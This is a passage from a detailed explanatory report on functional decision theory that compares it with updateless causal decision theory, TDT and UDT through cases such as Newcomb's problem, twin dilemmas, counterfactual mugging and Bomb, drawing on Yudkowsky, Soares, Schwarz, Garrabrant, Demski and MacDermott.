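This leaves the problem of how to draw the diagram. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for arrows that come from functions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In the twin dilemma, a reader can draw the arrows by hand because the story says that the twins reason alike. But when an agent meets a stranger, she has no general method for finding out whether the stranger's behaviour depends on her decision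 function.

They consider letting the agent suppose that she uses a different decision function, which is at least possible. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined the function she really has. To keep the prediction matched to the act, she must imagine that everyone who predicted her old function did so as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, chiefly how someone's prediction of her would differ if her function had a different output, and people seem to answer such questions fairly well. *Cheating Death in Damascus*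 more cautiously concedes that FDT needs a fuller theory of such suppositions, unless someone finds another way to specify FDT, and that it also needs an account of when two algorithms are similar.

The comparison with mathematicians is only partly apt. They don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so they can treat it as an open question. An FDT agent may be in the same position when she starts to deliberate. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent clever enough to follow the argument for one-boxing will be almost certain that she one-boxes. She still has to evaluate two-boxing, which is more like asking what else would be different if a proven theorem were false.

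Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that mathematicians do suppose things they know to be false in proofs by contradiction, where they accept whatever follows from the false assumption, including further contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

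He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent. She presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while making the supposition, but basic arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, and no ordinary probability function allows this. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes coherent suppositions.

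An agent who only follows the arrows in a diagram can avoid the explosion of contradictions, since she never works out everything that the false supposition implies. But her conclusions then depend on the arrows being right, and Schwarz asks how anyone is to draw them. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event happened at a particular time, but the output of a function has no time or place. One question is whether an agent who imagines FDT recommending a different act in one problem may hold fixed what it recommends in another. If she may not, she might choose an act in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares hold F(empty) fixed while they vary F(full) in the transparent-box calculation, but they give no general rule for when this is allowed.

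Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This is an ordinary contingent supposition, because some possible agents choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he sees no reason why that should matter.

Schwarz's proposal works well when a predictor has examined the agent, since the predictor would have made a different prediction about a different kind of agent. In this case it comes close to updateless CDT with a policy-level intervention. Its implications for twins are less clear. If the agent were a different kind of agent, the person in the other room might not be her twin. To conclude that she should cooperate, she must also suppose that the two of them would still be alike. The proposal removes the logical impossibility, but the agent still needs a rule for what else would change if she were different.

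Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT is no better off. In a deterministic world only one act is open to an agent, so a CDT agent also compares her real act with ones that can't happen. They say that she imagines her body doing one thing while her decision function outputs another. Schwarz disagrees. He says that a CDT agent who considers taking one box imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing. She need not imagine anything impossible if she supposes that she runs a different function, and CDT doesn't require any copy or prediction of her to change as well. FDT does require those changes, so the missing theory is a greater problem for an FDT agent.

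The gap remained in July 2026, when a commenter on the LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* described both impossible suppositions and the similarity of algorithms as unsolved problems. The commenter thought that solving the first alone would produce an agent who could reliably cooperate only with exact copies of herself.

### Three names for related theories

FDT is related to two earlier theories: Dai's 2009 proposal, known as updateless decision theory (UDT), and timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky published in 2010. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has explained that the 2017 paper used a new name because "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on and people had come to use it for many different theories.

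TDT is roughly FDT with updating. A TDT agent considers different outputs of her algorithm, but uses the probabilities she holds after making an observation. In FDT's formula, this would put e back to the right of the conditioning bar. The difference matters in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a larger sum, provided she would have paid on tails. A TDT agent who sees tails refuses, because she can no longer gain anything by paying.

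In UDT 1.1, a later version of Dai's theory, the agent chooses a whole policy, as the game with the coloured rooms requires. Soares recalled in the LessWrong thread that Dai did not endorse using causal diagrams for impossible suppositions. Dai hoped to condition on mathematical statements the way an EDT agent conditions on her act, and Soares believed this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

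Researchers close to the theory can mean different things by "FDT". In August 2021 Bensinger published *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Abram Demski of MIRI said that FDT may or may not be updateless, and that the version with updating is basically TDT. Bensinger thought the name was never meant to include TDT. In his view the FDT paper was meant to require updatelessness and to leave open whether the agent's suppositions are causal or evidential, though he admitted that the paper had not made this clear. Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, thought the paper's central idea was that an agent should identify with her algorithm, whatever that implied about updatelessness or the kind of supposition she should use.

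Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had understood the paper as favouring causal suppositions, and had been treating FDT as "updateless CDT". Under that shorthand there would be nothing to compare, so this report uses FDT to mean the theory for an algorithmic agent that is updateless and uses causal-style interventions, as the 2017 paper's formulas do. Updateless CDT still means the theory for a physical agent.

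## The agent as a physical object and the agent as an algorithm

Carlsmith sorted decision theories by two questions: whether an agent supposes her options causally or evidentially, and whether she updates on what she observes. Under that scheme, FDT and updateless CDT look like the same theory. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant replied that they differ on a third question, whether the agent thinks "I am an algorithm" or "I am a physical object". Each answer is an agent ontology, an assumption about what kind of thing the agent is. Garrabrant believed most decision theorists had never really considered the algorithmic answer, although regular readers of LessWrong found it obvious.

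### Eight theories from three choices

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations, which Garrabrant pictured as a cube. He gave no formulas, but they follow from the rules for CDT, EDT, updateless CDT and FDT. As before, A and Π stand for the agent's physical act and policy, and F stands for the plan that her decision function implements. In each cell, the agent chooses the act a or policy π that maximises the expression.

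| | Physical object | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updating | E(U ∣ A = a, e): EDT | E(U ∣ F(e) = a, e) |
| Causal, updating | E(U ∣ do(A = a), e): CDT | E(U ∣ do(F(e) = a), e): roughly TDT |
| Evidential, updateless | E(U ∣ Π = π): updateless EDT | E(U ∣ F = π): roughly what Dai intended |
| Causal, updateless | E(U ∣ do(Π = π)): updateless CDT | E(U ∣ do(F = π)): FDT |

FDT and updateless CDT share the bottom row. Both rules can be written as "choose the π that maximises E(U | do(X = π))", where X is Π in updateless CDT and F in FDT. In that sense they share a decision rule. But a diagram of physical events has no node F for the agent's decision function. To use FDT, the agent has to add that node, so she changes the diagram as well as the variable.

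Garrabrant held firm views about only two of the three choices. He favoured treating the agent as an algorithm, and he reported a general consensus at MIRI and on LessWrong against updating. He was less sure whether suppositions should be causal or evidential, and suspected that the question might stop making sense once an agent correctly identified with her algorithm. He was also drawn to the view that an ideal reasoner would be evidential, updateless and algorithmic. But he thought real reasoners might need the other options as tools, because they fall short of the ideal and pretending otherwise could be catastrophic.

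Demski thought every choice except the algorithmic one was still open to debate. He said that basically anyone who has thought about the matter very much agrees that you control the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble you. That may be true of his colleagues, but many philosophers who defend CDT have thought about it at length and deny that an agent controls her twin.

### Instances and policies

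Carlsmith had suggested that an agent who identifies with her algorithm evaluates different algorithms. Demski thought this was not quite right, because an agent can't change her whole algorithm. What she controls is the policy that her algorithm implements. He also thought that the algorithmic picture combined two ideas that people can accept separately, so he divided the choice between object and algorithm into three options:

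- "I am my one instance." The agent evaluates the acts of a single physical system, and averages over the possibilities if she doesn't know which system she is.
- "I am my instances." She evaluates an act as though every system running her algorithm will perform it, so she has no need to ask which one she is.
- "I am my policy." She evaluates whole policies.

Someone can think of herself as all her instances without thinking in terms of policies. Demski believed that this was once common on LessWrong, and that it explained why people who handled Newcomb's problem well were confused by the version with transparent boxes. In that version, the predictor responds to what the agent would do if she saw a full box, which is a fact about her policy. An agent who considers only acts can't see how her act is connected to the box being full. Some people overlooked this connection and concluded that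 the problem was badly defined.

The game with the coloured rooms separates the same two ideas. A player who controls every instance of herself that sees red still can't coordinate with the instance that sees blue unless she chooses the whole policy.

Demski's list has no place for updateless CDT, whose agent is one physical object but evaluates policies. Crossing his two ideas makes room for it:

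| | Evaluates acts | Evaluates policies |
|---|---|---|
| For one instance | CDT | Updateless CDT |
| For all instances | FDT, act version | FDT, policy version |

Carlsmith wasn't sure that evaluating policies as a physical object, as updateless causal decision theory does, "ends up different from treating yourself as an algorithm", as functional decision theory does. The two approaches don't differ in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the agent, because a change to her physical policy then also affects the prediction.

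With twins, the answer depends on which physical thing holds the policy. Suppose the twins are two computers, both running a program compiled from the same source file. If the agent's policy is the compiled program in her own machine, changing it does nothing to her twin, and she defects. If her policy is the source file, where Barnett would place it, changing it changes both machines, and she cooperates. Carlsmith's doubt is justified in that case. But suppose two programmers who never met wrote programs that compute the same function. The programs have no common source file, so an updateless CDT agent can't change anything that would affect her twin. An FDT agent still treats both acts as depending on F. The theories therefore differ, but in fewer twin cases than the story suggests without these details.

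### What "I" refers to

According to *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Soares has recently been the most explicit writer about the picture behind FDT, in his notes on an essay by Carlsmith. The essay describes two deterministic copies of an agent in identical rooms, light years apart, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too. Carlsmith thinks the agent should cooperate with such a copy, but he finds the situation close to magical, because she seems able to write on a board that no signal from her could reach in time.

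Soares answered that it seems magical only if "you" refers to one of the two bodies. Someone who knew every physical fact about the copies and their rooms would have nothing left to learn about which of them was really you. He compared this to a quantum coin toss in which both results occur. A person who looks at the coin becomes two people, one who saw heads and one who saw tails, but before looking she isn't secretly one or the other. Similarly, he suggested, "you" refers to both copies until they observe different things, and both arms move when you write, without anything having to travel between them.

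People don't meet exact copies of their whole minds, so Soares distinguished a person from her decision algorithm, which is a much smaller part of her and turns up in many more places. A predictor might have no idea what picture you would draw on a whiteboard and still be able to tell that you would take one box, because she had modelled a simple piece of your reasoning. Soares's other example was a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but one who goes alone catches nothing. If both players recognise the game and do the same calculation, that calculation controls what both of them do, without either player controlling the other.

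This is a weaker claim than "I am an algorithm". Soares thinks that his decision procedure controls what happens after each point at which something runs it, and some of those points may be in his past. He does not think that he, with all his memories and habits, controls the past. Carlsmith replied that he identifies with the whole person, so if some distant creature ran his algorithm, he would still feel that he was controlling something other than himself. He found Soares's way of talking coherent but expected the disagreement to become one about words, and Soares conceded that it might be about how one defines "you".

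An agent can follow FDT without settling whether she is an algorithm, but she has to accept that the algorithm makes the decision and that she should choose as though she were setting its output everywhere. A CDT agent could agree with Soares about every copy and shared calculation and still ask why she should choose on behalf of all of them.

A physicalist has a more basic objection. Decision theory is meant to guide things that act, and only physical things act. An algorithm is a mathematical object, which can describe what a brain or a chip does but can't move an arm or put money in a box. On this view, the claim that one calculation controls both hunters is a summary of two separate causal processes, one in each hunter's brain.

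Defenders of FDT can accept most of this. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that implementations of one function have the same results "for logical rather than causal reasons", so the theory does not need functions to cause anything. Similarly, we can explain why two calculators both show 7336 by saying that 7336 is the sum, without claiming that the sum physically affected the displays.

The objection is stronger when put as a question about which description to use. If an algorithm is a way of describing a brain, one brain will fit many descriptions. A stranger may be running the agent's algorithm under a coarse description, while even a close copy is not under a fine enough one. The physical facts about the two brains don't seem to determine which description to use. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid this problem by starting from what CDT recommends and counting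 two algorithms as equivalent only if somebody can construct the equivalence. It does not define when two algorithms are the same in the abstract.

The algorithmic picture has a practical advantage for agents that are computer programs. A program can contain its own source code and work out what would follow if that code output "cooperate". It can't know the exact physical state of the machine running it, so options defined in terms of that state would be hard for it to use. People can't read their own source code, so they don't get the same benefit.

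### The same beliefs with different suppositions

In the twin dilemma, a CDT agent can be certain that her twin will match her. She might give probability r to both cooperating, 1 − r to both defecting, and zero to any other outcome. An FDT agent can have the same probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent's decision is sensitive to the fact that her twin is a twin, and that "this information is not tossed out", which wrongly suggests that a CDT agent ignores something she ought to know.

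When the CDT agent finishes reasoning, she concludes that she will defect. Then r is zero, and she correctly expects to leave with $1,000. She differs from the FDT agent only in what she imagines would happen if she cooperated. She holds her twin's defection fixed, so she imagines leaving with nothing, although she is certain that this will not happen. The FDT agent imagines both twins cooperating. Both agents would accept a bet at any odds that the twins' acts will match.

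Several commenters on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* took this kind of point to show that FDT needs no special claims about what exists. One observed that a clever CDT agent playing against another knows that they will give the same answer, and that the outcome depends on how she arranges her causal graph when she decides. On this account, FDT is a different view about where to cut the graph. The commenter compared the FDT agent to a mathematician who believes in mathematical truth without believing that numbers exist in a realm of their own. Another suggested that an agent who models different versions of the present may just be using them as shorthand for the predictor's reasoning, and the predictor certainly exists.

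The post itself defends the opposite view, using the case of an AI that receives a blackmail demand the moment someone switches it on. The AI has had no chance to commit itself to anything beforehand, and the post considers three answers to why it should still refuse. There may be other branches of reality in which its refusal prevents the blackmail. Its refusal may make its present situation impossible, so that something else happened. Or it may be the abstract computation rather than the machine that received the demand. All three are claims about what reality is like, and *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces the series containing the post, promises an argument that the claims FDT needs are true.

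Dai added that he had been open about such commitments in his 2009 proposal. It describes the agent as a program with goals about the behaviour of other programs and mathematical objects, and Dai had suggested taking seriously the possibility that all mathematical structures exist. He agreed that the presentation of FDT had played down these commitments.

However, the blackmail case is poor evidence about whether to model the agent as a physical object or as an algorithm. An updateless CDT agent whose policy is its original source code also refuses to pay, so its refusal also needs explaining. The appeals to other branches and to impossible situations would work equally well for a physical agent and an algorithmic one. Only the suggestion that the agent might be the computation distinguishes FDT from updateless CDT. The post acknowledges that it mostly uses "FDT" to mean updatelessness.

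A better argument for the importance of ontology starts from how an agent imagines acting otherwise. She has to change something that she counts as her own choice and leave other things as they are, so what she may change depends on what she takes herself to be. Suppose a bank charges the same fee at every branch. A branch manager who imagines waiving it pictures customers arriving from the other branches, while a director who imagines the bank waiving it pictures every branch losing the income. They agree about every fee the bank has charged and will charge, but they vary different things because the manager is deciding for one branch and the director for the whole bank.

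A CDT agent who holds her twin's act fixed treats herself as one body, whether or not she has a theory about it. She agrees with the FDT agent about what will happen, but that doesn't show that the way each of them models the agent is irrelevant.

The FDT agent can add that the manager could waive the fee at her branch alone, whereas neither twin ever acts without the other doing the same, and that in this respect each twin is more like the director. A CDT agent will answer that two things can always occur together without either controlling the other, and that the director, unlike a twin, can send instructions.

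The bank example also suggests that an agent may need less metaphysics than talk of abstract objects implies. A bank with forty branches is no more abstract than a bank with one. A physicalist could likewise hold that one decision settles what several bodies do, without believing that algorithms exist in their own right. This view is strained when the predictor works with pencil and paper, because the agent would have to count marks on a page among the things her decision settles. It is then more natural to say that the marks and her brain compute the same function. FDT requires an answer about how much a decision settles, and identifying with an algorithm is one way to reach it.

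### One diagram for all the theories

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli compare the theories using one type of diagram, the mechanised causal graph. This is a causal diagram with an extra node for each event, called its mechanism, which determines how the event responds to the events before it. An act's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In a problem with only one decision, this is her policy, Π.

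For Newcomb's problem, the graph has two routes from the policy to the payoff:

- Π → act → payoff
- Π → predictor's mechanism → prediction → payoff

An EDT agent conditions on her act, which is evidence about her policy, Π, and therefore about the predictor's mechanism, the prediction and the payoff. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from Π to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the prediction. In this problem, updateless CDT agents and FDT agents perform the same operation on the same graph, because both intervene on Π, which affects the payoff through both the act and the prediction.

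MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. In the twin dilemma, FDT and updateless CDT can agree on how to measure the agent's policy, which only requires finding out what she would do, but they disagree about what it means to intervene on it. A physical intervention changes the result of compiling the source code in the agent's own machine and leaves her twin's program unchanged. Under a logical intervention, the source code compiles differently everywhere, so her twin's program changes too. The physical graph has arrows from the shared source code to each twin's policy, while the logical graph has an arrow from the agent's policy to her twin's.

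The paper lists six theories and their advice:

| Theory | What the agent does in the graph | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and the observation | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act, conditions on the observation | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | As CDT, but in the logical graph | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
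| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the policy, physical graph | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes on the policy, logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Garrabrant's cube has eight cells, but MacDermott and colleagues see no clear difference between modelling an evidential agent as an object and modelling her as an algorithm. Evidence about what she decides here and now is also evidence about what agents like her decide in situations like hers. If she is certain that her body will do what her decision function outputs, then learning "A = a" is equivalent to learning "F(e) = a", and conditioning on either gives the same expected utility. This equivalence does not extend to interventions, because do(A = a) cuts the link between the act and the function, while do(F(e) = a) leaves it in place.

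The choice between object and algorithm therefore depends on the choice between causal and evidential suppositions, since it matters only to an agent who evaluates her options by intervention. MacDermott and colleagues treat the two choices as one, with three options: evidential, physically causal and logically causal. Dai's theory may be an exception. He meant it to be evidential, updateless and algorithmic, yet it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion. MacDermott and colleagues suspect that it actually relies on logical dependence.

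These graphs partly support the view that FDT and updateless CDT differ only in how they model the agent. Both theories perform the same operation on a policy and differ only in what else changes with it. Of the three problems in the table, only the twin dilemma separates them. But the graphs represent this difference as one about causation, and an agent could use the logical graph without any opinion about whether she is an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues do not claim that their way of dividing the theories is more fundamental than Garrabrant's.

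The direction of the arrow between the twins favours the view that the dispute concerns suppositions. MacDermott and colleagues draw it from the agent to her twin because they model the world from her point of view. Her twin would draw it the other way, but a graph of what exists should not depend on whose point of view is used. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by drawing a single node for the function, with arrows to both twins. However, their graph then makes physical events depend on a mathematical object, so the physicalist's objection applies again.

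Those who treat the dispute as one about suppositions still have to explain how anyone could learn what a logical intervention would do. An experimenter can estimate the quantities that an updateless CDT agent needs by assigning policies to agents at random. MacDermott and colleagues know of no corresponding procedure for logical interventions, even in principle, and call this FDT's "epistemic problem". If the twins' programs came from one source file, an experimenter could give each pair of machines a randomly chosen file and compare their winnings. Pairs with a cooperating program would average $1,000,000 and pairs with a defecting one $1,000, which are FDT's figures. But handing out files is a physical intervention, and it does not help with programs that different people wrote independently.

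MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It requires only observations of similar agents' policies and winnings, and it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. An agent who followed it could think of herself as a single physical object and still cooperate with her twin, so the appeal of cooperating is not enough to show that she is an algorithm.

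## Where the two theories give different advice

An updateless CDT agent and an FDT agent both look for the policy with the highest expected utility under their prior. They can choose differently only if something that affects their payoff changes with the decision function F but not with the physical policy Π, or with Π but not with F. This doesn't happen in most of the dilemmas used to argue for or against FDT. Unless otherwise noted, the calculations below assume that the updateless CDT agent intervenes on her policy and that she already had that policy when the predictor examined her.

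### Transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing it. The agent can respond in two ways to a full box and in two ways to an empty one, so she has four policies. With a 99% accurate predictor, their values are:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
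| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

Both agents arrive at these figures, but from different suppositions. The updateless CDT agent supposes that her brain or source code was different when the predictor examined it. The FDT agent, as Schwarz describes her, considers what would happen if the right choice according to FDT were different. The prediction changes under either supposition, so both agents leave the $1,000.

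Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the $1,000 partly by appealing to the value of information. Economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. But an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If she can't see the boxes, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see them, she takes both and expects $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 not to look, provided the predictor knew about the blindfold. An FDT agent would pay up to $10 to look, because looking lets her pick up the $1,000 in the 1% of cases where the large box is empty.

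An updateless CDT agent would also pay the $10. Yudkowsky and Soares's other arguments, which appeal to larger winnings and advance commitments, support updateless CDT just as well because they are reasons to evaluate policies by the prior, whatever the agent thinks she is.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on Parfit's story of the stranded traveller, whom a driver will rescue only if he believes her promise to pay. The reward is $1,000, dying in the desert would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying.

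If her policy is to pay, the driver takes her home 99% of the time, which costs her $1,000, and wrongly leaves her behind the other 1%. Her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If her policy is to keep the money, the driver sees through her promise and leaves her behind 99% of the time, so her expected loss is $990,000. Both updateless agents therefore pay after they arrive. CDT and EDT agents refuse, because they count the rescue as settled once they are home.

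The driver's judgement depends on Π because he reads the traveller's face, which reflects the state of her brain. It also depends on F, though less directly. She blushes because she has worked out what she will do at the cash machine, and that action is an output of her decision function.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this case "precisely equivalent" to the transparent boxes, and the figures match once $1,001,000 is added to each result, which turns a loss of $10,990 into a gain of $990,010 and a loss of $990,000 into a gain of $11,000. Many people nevertheless think the traveller should pay and the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the wording may explain the difference, or that cheating someone who saved your life feels like a betrayal, and they conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust.

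A causal decision theorist can draw a different lesson. The dollar amounts are stipulated to cover everything the traveller cares about, including any gratitude to the driver, so she has no further moral reason to pay. Readers may find that hard to keep in mind. If they think she should pay because she owes the driver something, their intuition doesn't support either updateless theory.

### Counterfactual mugging

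In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009, a predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000 if she expects that it would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent knows it.

If the predictor is always right, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so both updateless agents pay. If she is less reliable, but equally accurate about people who pay and people who refuse, paying is still the better policy as long as her accuracy is above only 50.5%.

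Barnett works through a version with $5 and $1,000,000 and notes that a policy-based theory's advice depends on how one models the coin. If the agent fixes the coin at tails because she saw it land tails, paying only loses her $5. If she treats it as a fair coin that might have landed either way, paying has an expected value of $499,997.50. Barnett's rule against conditioning on such observations leads to the second model, as does FDT's formula, which needs no separate rule.

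Barnett also considers a swindler who tosses a coin until it lands tails and then asks for the money. This is a different decision problem, because paying never brings any reward, and an updateless agent who knew about the trick would refuse. If she didn't know, but thought beforehand that a share s of such approaches would be swindles, paying would be worth $4,950 × (1 − s) − $100 × s, so she would pay unless s was above about 98%. Swindlers could take a good deal of money from either kind of agent before she had reason to stop.

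A variant replaces the coin with a fact of arithmetic, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. An agent whose prior includes all of arithmetic gives one answer a probability of 1. If that is the answer on which she has to pay, a policy of paying is a certain loss, so she refuses. An agent whose prior leaves the digit open pays, as she would with a coin. Whether an agent pays therefore depends on her prior, and an FDT agent and an updateless CDT agent can share the same prior. The FDT agent's prior has to include probabilities for the outputs of mathematical functions, but an updateless CDT agent can also be unsure of a digit she has never computed.

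### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem tests whether an agent can ignore a correlation. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent who treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000, so she refrains. She would calculate the same values for two-boxing and one-boxing, respectively, in Newcomb's problem.

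An updateless CDT agent who intervenes on her policy leaves p, her probability of having the lesion, unchanged. Refraining is worth $1,000,000 × (0.99 − 0.98p), and smoking is worth $1,000 more, so she smokes. The FDT agent also leaves p unchanged, and she smokes too.

The two agents agree because neither agent's intervention changes the lesion. The lesion helps form the agent's policy and involves no prediction of her decision. Barnett says the same about the termites in the blackmail letter, and both an updateless CDT agent and an FDT agent refuse to pay in that case.

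Updateless CDT agrees with FDT here only if the lesion is kept separate from the policy, as Barnett does. If the lesion were part of the policy, refraining would be worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so the updateless CDT agent would refrain. The FDT agent would still smoke, because a physical policy can have connections that a function's output lacks.

### Bomb

Critics of FDT most often cite Bomb, a case from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never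 face another predictor.

Suppose the simulated agent also saw a bomb. If the real agent's policy is to take the left box even when it holds a bomb, the predictor almost always leaves that box empty and she pays nothing, but once in a trillion trillion cases she burns. If her policy is to take the right box when she sees a bomb, the predictor almost always puts a bomb in the left box and she pays $100. The first policy has the lower expected cost unless she values her life at more than about $100 trillion trillion. If she values it at $1,000,000, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use for the hitchhiker, the first policy's expected cost is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. The FDT agent therefore takes the left box even though she can see the bomb in it.

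MacAskill objects that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the most utility. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility to do that. The agent in Bomb knows that taking the left box will kill her and that taking the right box will cost her $100.

However, the calculation doesn't require the agent to be an algorithm. If the predictor built the simulation by examining her, a change to her physical policy would have changed the simulation too. An updateless CDT agent therefore gets the same figures and also takes the left box. Conversely, an agent can identify with her algorithm and survive. The updating version of FDT, which takes both transparent boxes in MacDermott and colleagues' comparison, treats the visible bomb as a settled fact and pays the $100. Guaranteed Payoffs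 also rules out leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box, paying the driver once safely in the city, and paying the mugger after tails. This objection to evaluating policies by a superseded prior counts equally against both theories. The complaint about logically impossible suppositions, by contrast, applies to FDT but not to updateless CDT.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies to MacAskill's critique point by point, beginning with Bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* emphasises that the prediction in Newcomb's problem subjunctively depends on the agent's own decision procedure. If the prediction in Bomb does too, an agent who takes the left box will almost never find a bomb in it. Defenders of FDT also say that judging this policy by the one case in which it fails is like judging a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one only by the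 time it lost.

The comparison with a bet fits the calculation but fits the agent's situation less well. A gambler who has lost can't take back her stake, whereas the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live, unless she bound herself earlier. The defender has to add that her policy was like a stake already placed, even if she never thought about it. Even a CDT agent would have bound herself to take the left box if someone had offered her the chance before the predictor examined her. The dispute is whether an agent who never received that offer should act as though she had accepted it, and FDT and updateless CDT give the same answer.

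The case also depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the predictor showed her an empty left box, she took it, and the predictor left the real one empty except by mistake. The best policy is then to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb, at an expected cost of $100 divided by a trillion trillion. Both updateless agents would follow this policy and pay the $100 if they saw a bomb, so Bomb is an objection to them only if the simulated agent saw the bomb too.

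### Twins with and without a common origin

In the twin dilemma, the two theories give different advice only for some pairs of twins. Barnett describes two ways a pair of artificial agents could come to run the same decision procedure. In one, a professor writes a precise algorithm on a whiteboard and two graduate students each build an agent that follows it. In the other, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students, without communicating, happen to design agents with the same algorithm.

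In the first story, the writing on the whiteboard works like a shared source file. An updateless CDT agent who intervenes on the writing changes both machines, so she cooperates, as an FDT agent does.

In the second story, the professor's instruction doesn't specify an algorithm, so it can't be the agent's policy. The agent's policy begins with her own designer's work, and intervening on that doesn't change the other agent, so under updateless CDT she defects. The students may have had the same teachers and read the same books, which would explain why their designs match, but her intervention doesn't change those earlier influences. An FDT agent still cooperates.

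So in the second story, two updateless CDT agents get $1,000 each, while two FDT agents get $1,000,000 each. The members of each pair are as alike as those in the first story. They have the same code, the same payoffs and, apart from how they were made, the same evidence about each other. An updateless CDT agent needs that history to decide, but an FDT agent doesn't once she knows that the other agent computes the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares give the extreme version, in which two species with no contact develop and adopt the same decision theory.

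Copying a program late enough gives the same result as the shared whiteboard. Suppose an engineer finishes a program on Monday, copies it on Tuesday, and has the two copies play each other on Wednesday. An updateless CDT agent who intervenes on the program as it stood on Monday changes both players, so she cooperates. If she intervened on her own code after the copying, as Soares and Fallenstein assume, she would defect.

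It also matters whether the original program already contained the policy. Suppose that on Monday it had no settled way of handling a prisoner's dilemma, and its two copies then learned the same policy from different training data. The original didn't represent that policy, so each copy contains its own earliest faithful representation of it. The updateless CDT agent would then defect despite the shared ancestor, while an FDT agent who knew that the two functions were now identical would cooperate. If both copies had instead worked out the policy by a procedure already in the original, changing the original would change them both, and the updateless CDT agent would cooperate too.

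### A prediction older than the agent

A predictor's prediction can also match the choice of an agent she has never examined. Suppose that thirty years ago a predictor worked out on paper what an agent with certain beliefs, goals and methods of reasoning would do in Newcomb's problem. She filled the closed box or left it empty, then burned her notes. An engineer who has never heard of her has now built exactly such an agent, and it is standing in front of the boxes.

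Nothing physical represented the updateless CDT agent's policy until the engineer began work, so intervening on that policy can't affect the prediction, and she takes both boxes. The FDT agent intervenes on F, which changes what the predictor would have worked out on paper, so she takes one box.

If the engineer had found the notes and built the agent from them, the notes would count as the agent's original design, and the updateless CDT agent would take one box. Updateless CDT's advice therefore depends on whether someone burned the notes, even though the predictor's accuracy and the amounts in the boxes are the same either way. A defender of updateless CDT can reply that causal influence often passes through physical objects such as notes, and that CDT has always required agents to consider what they can cause.

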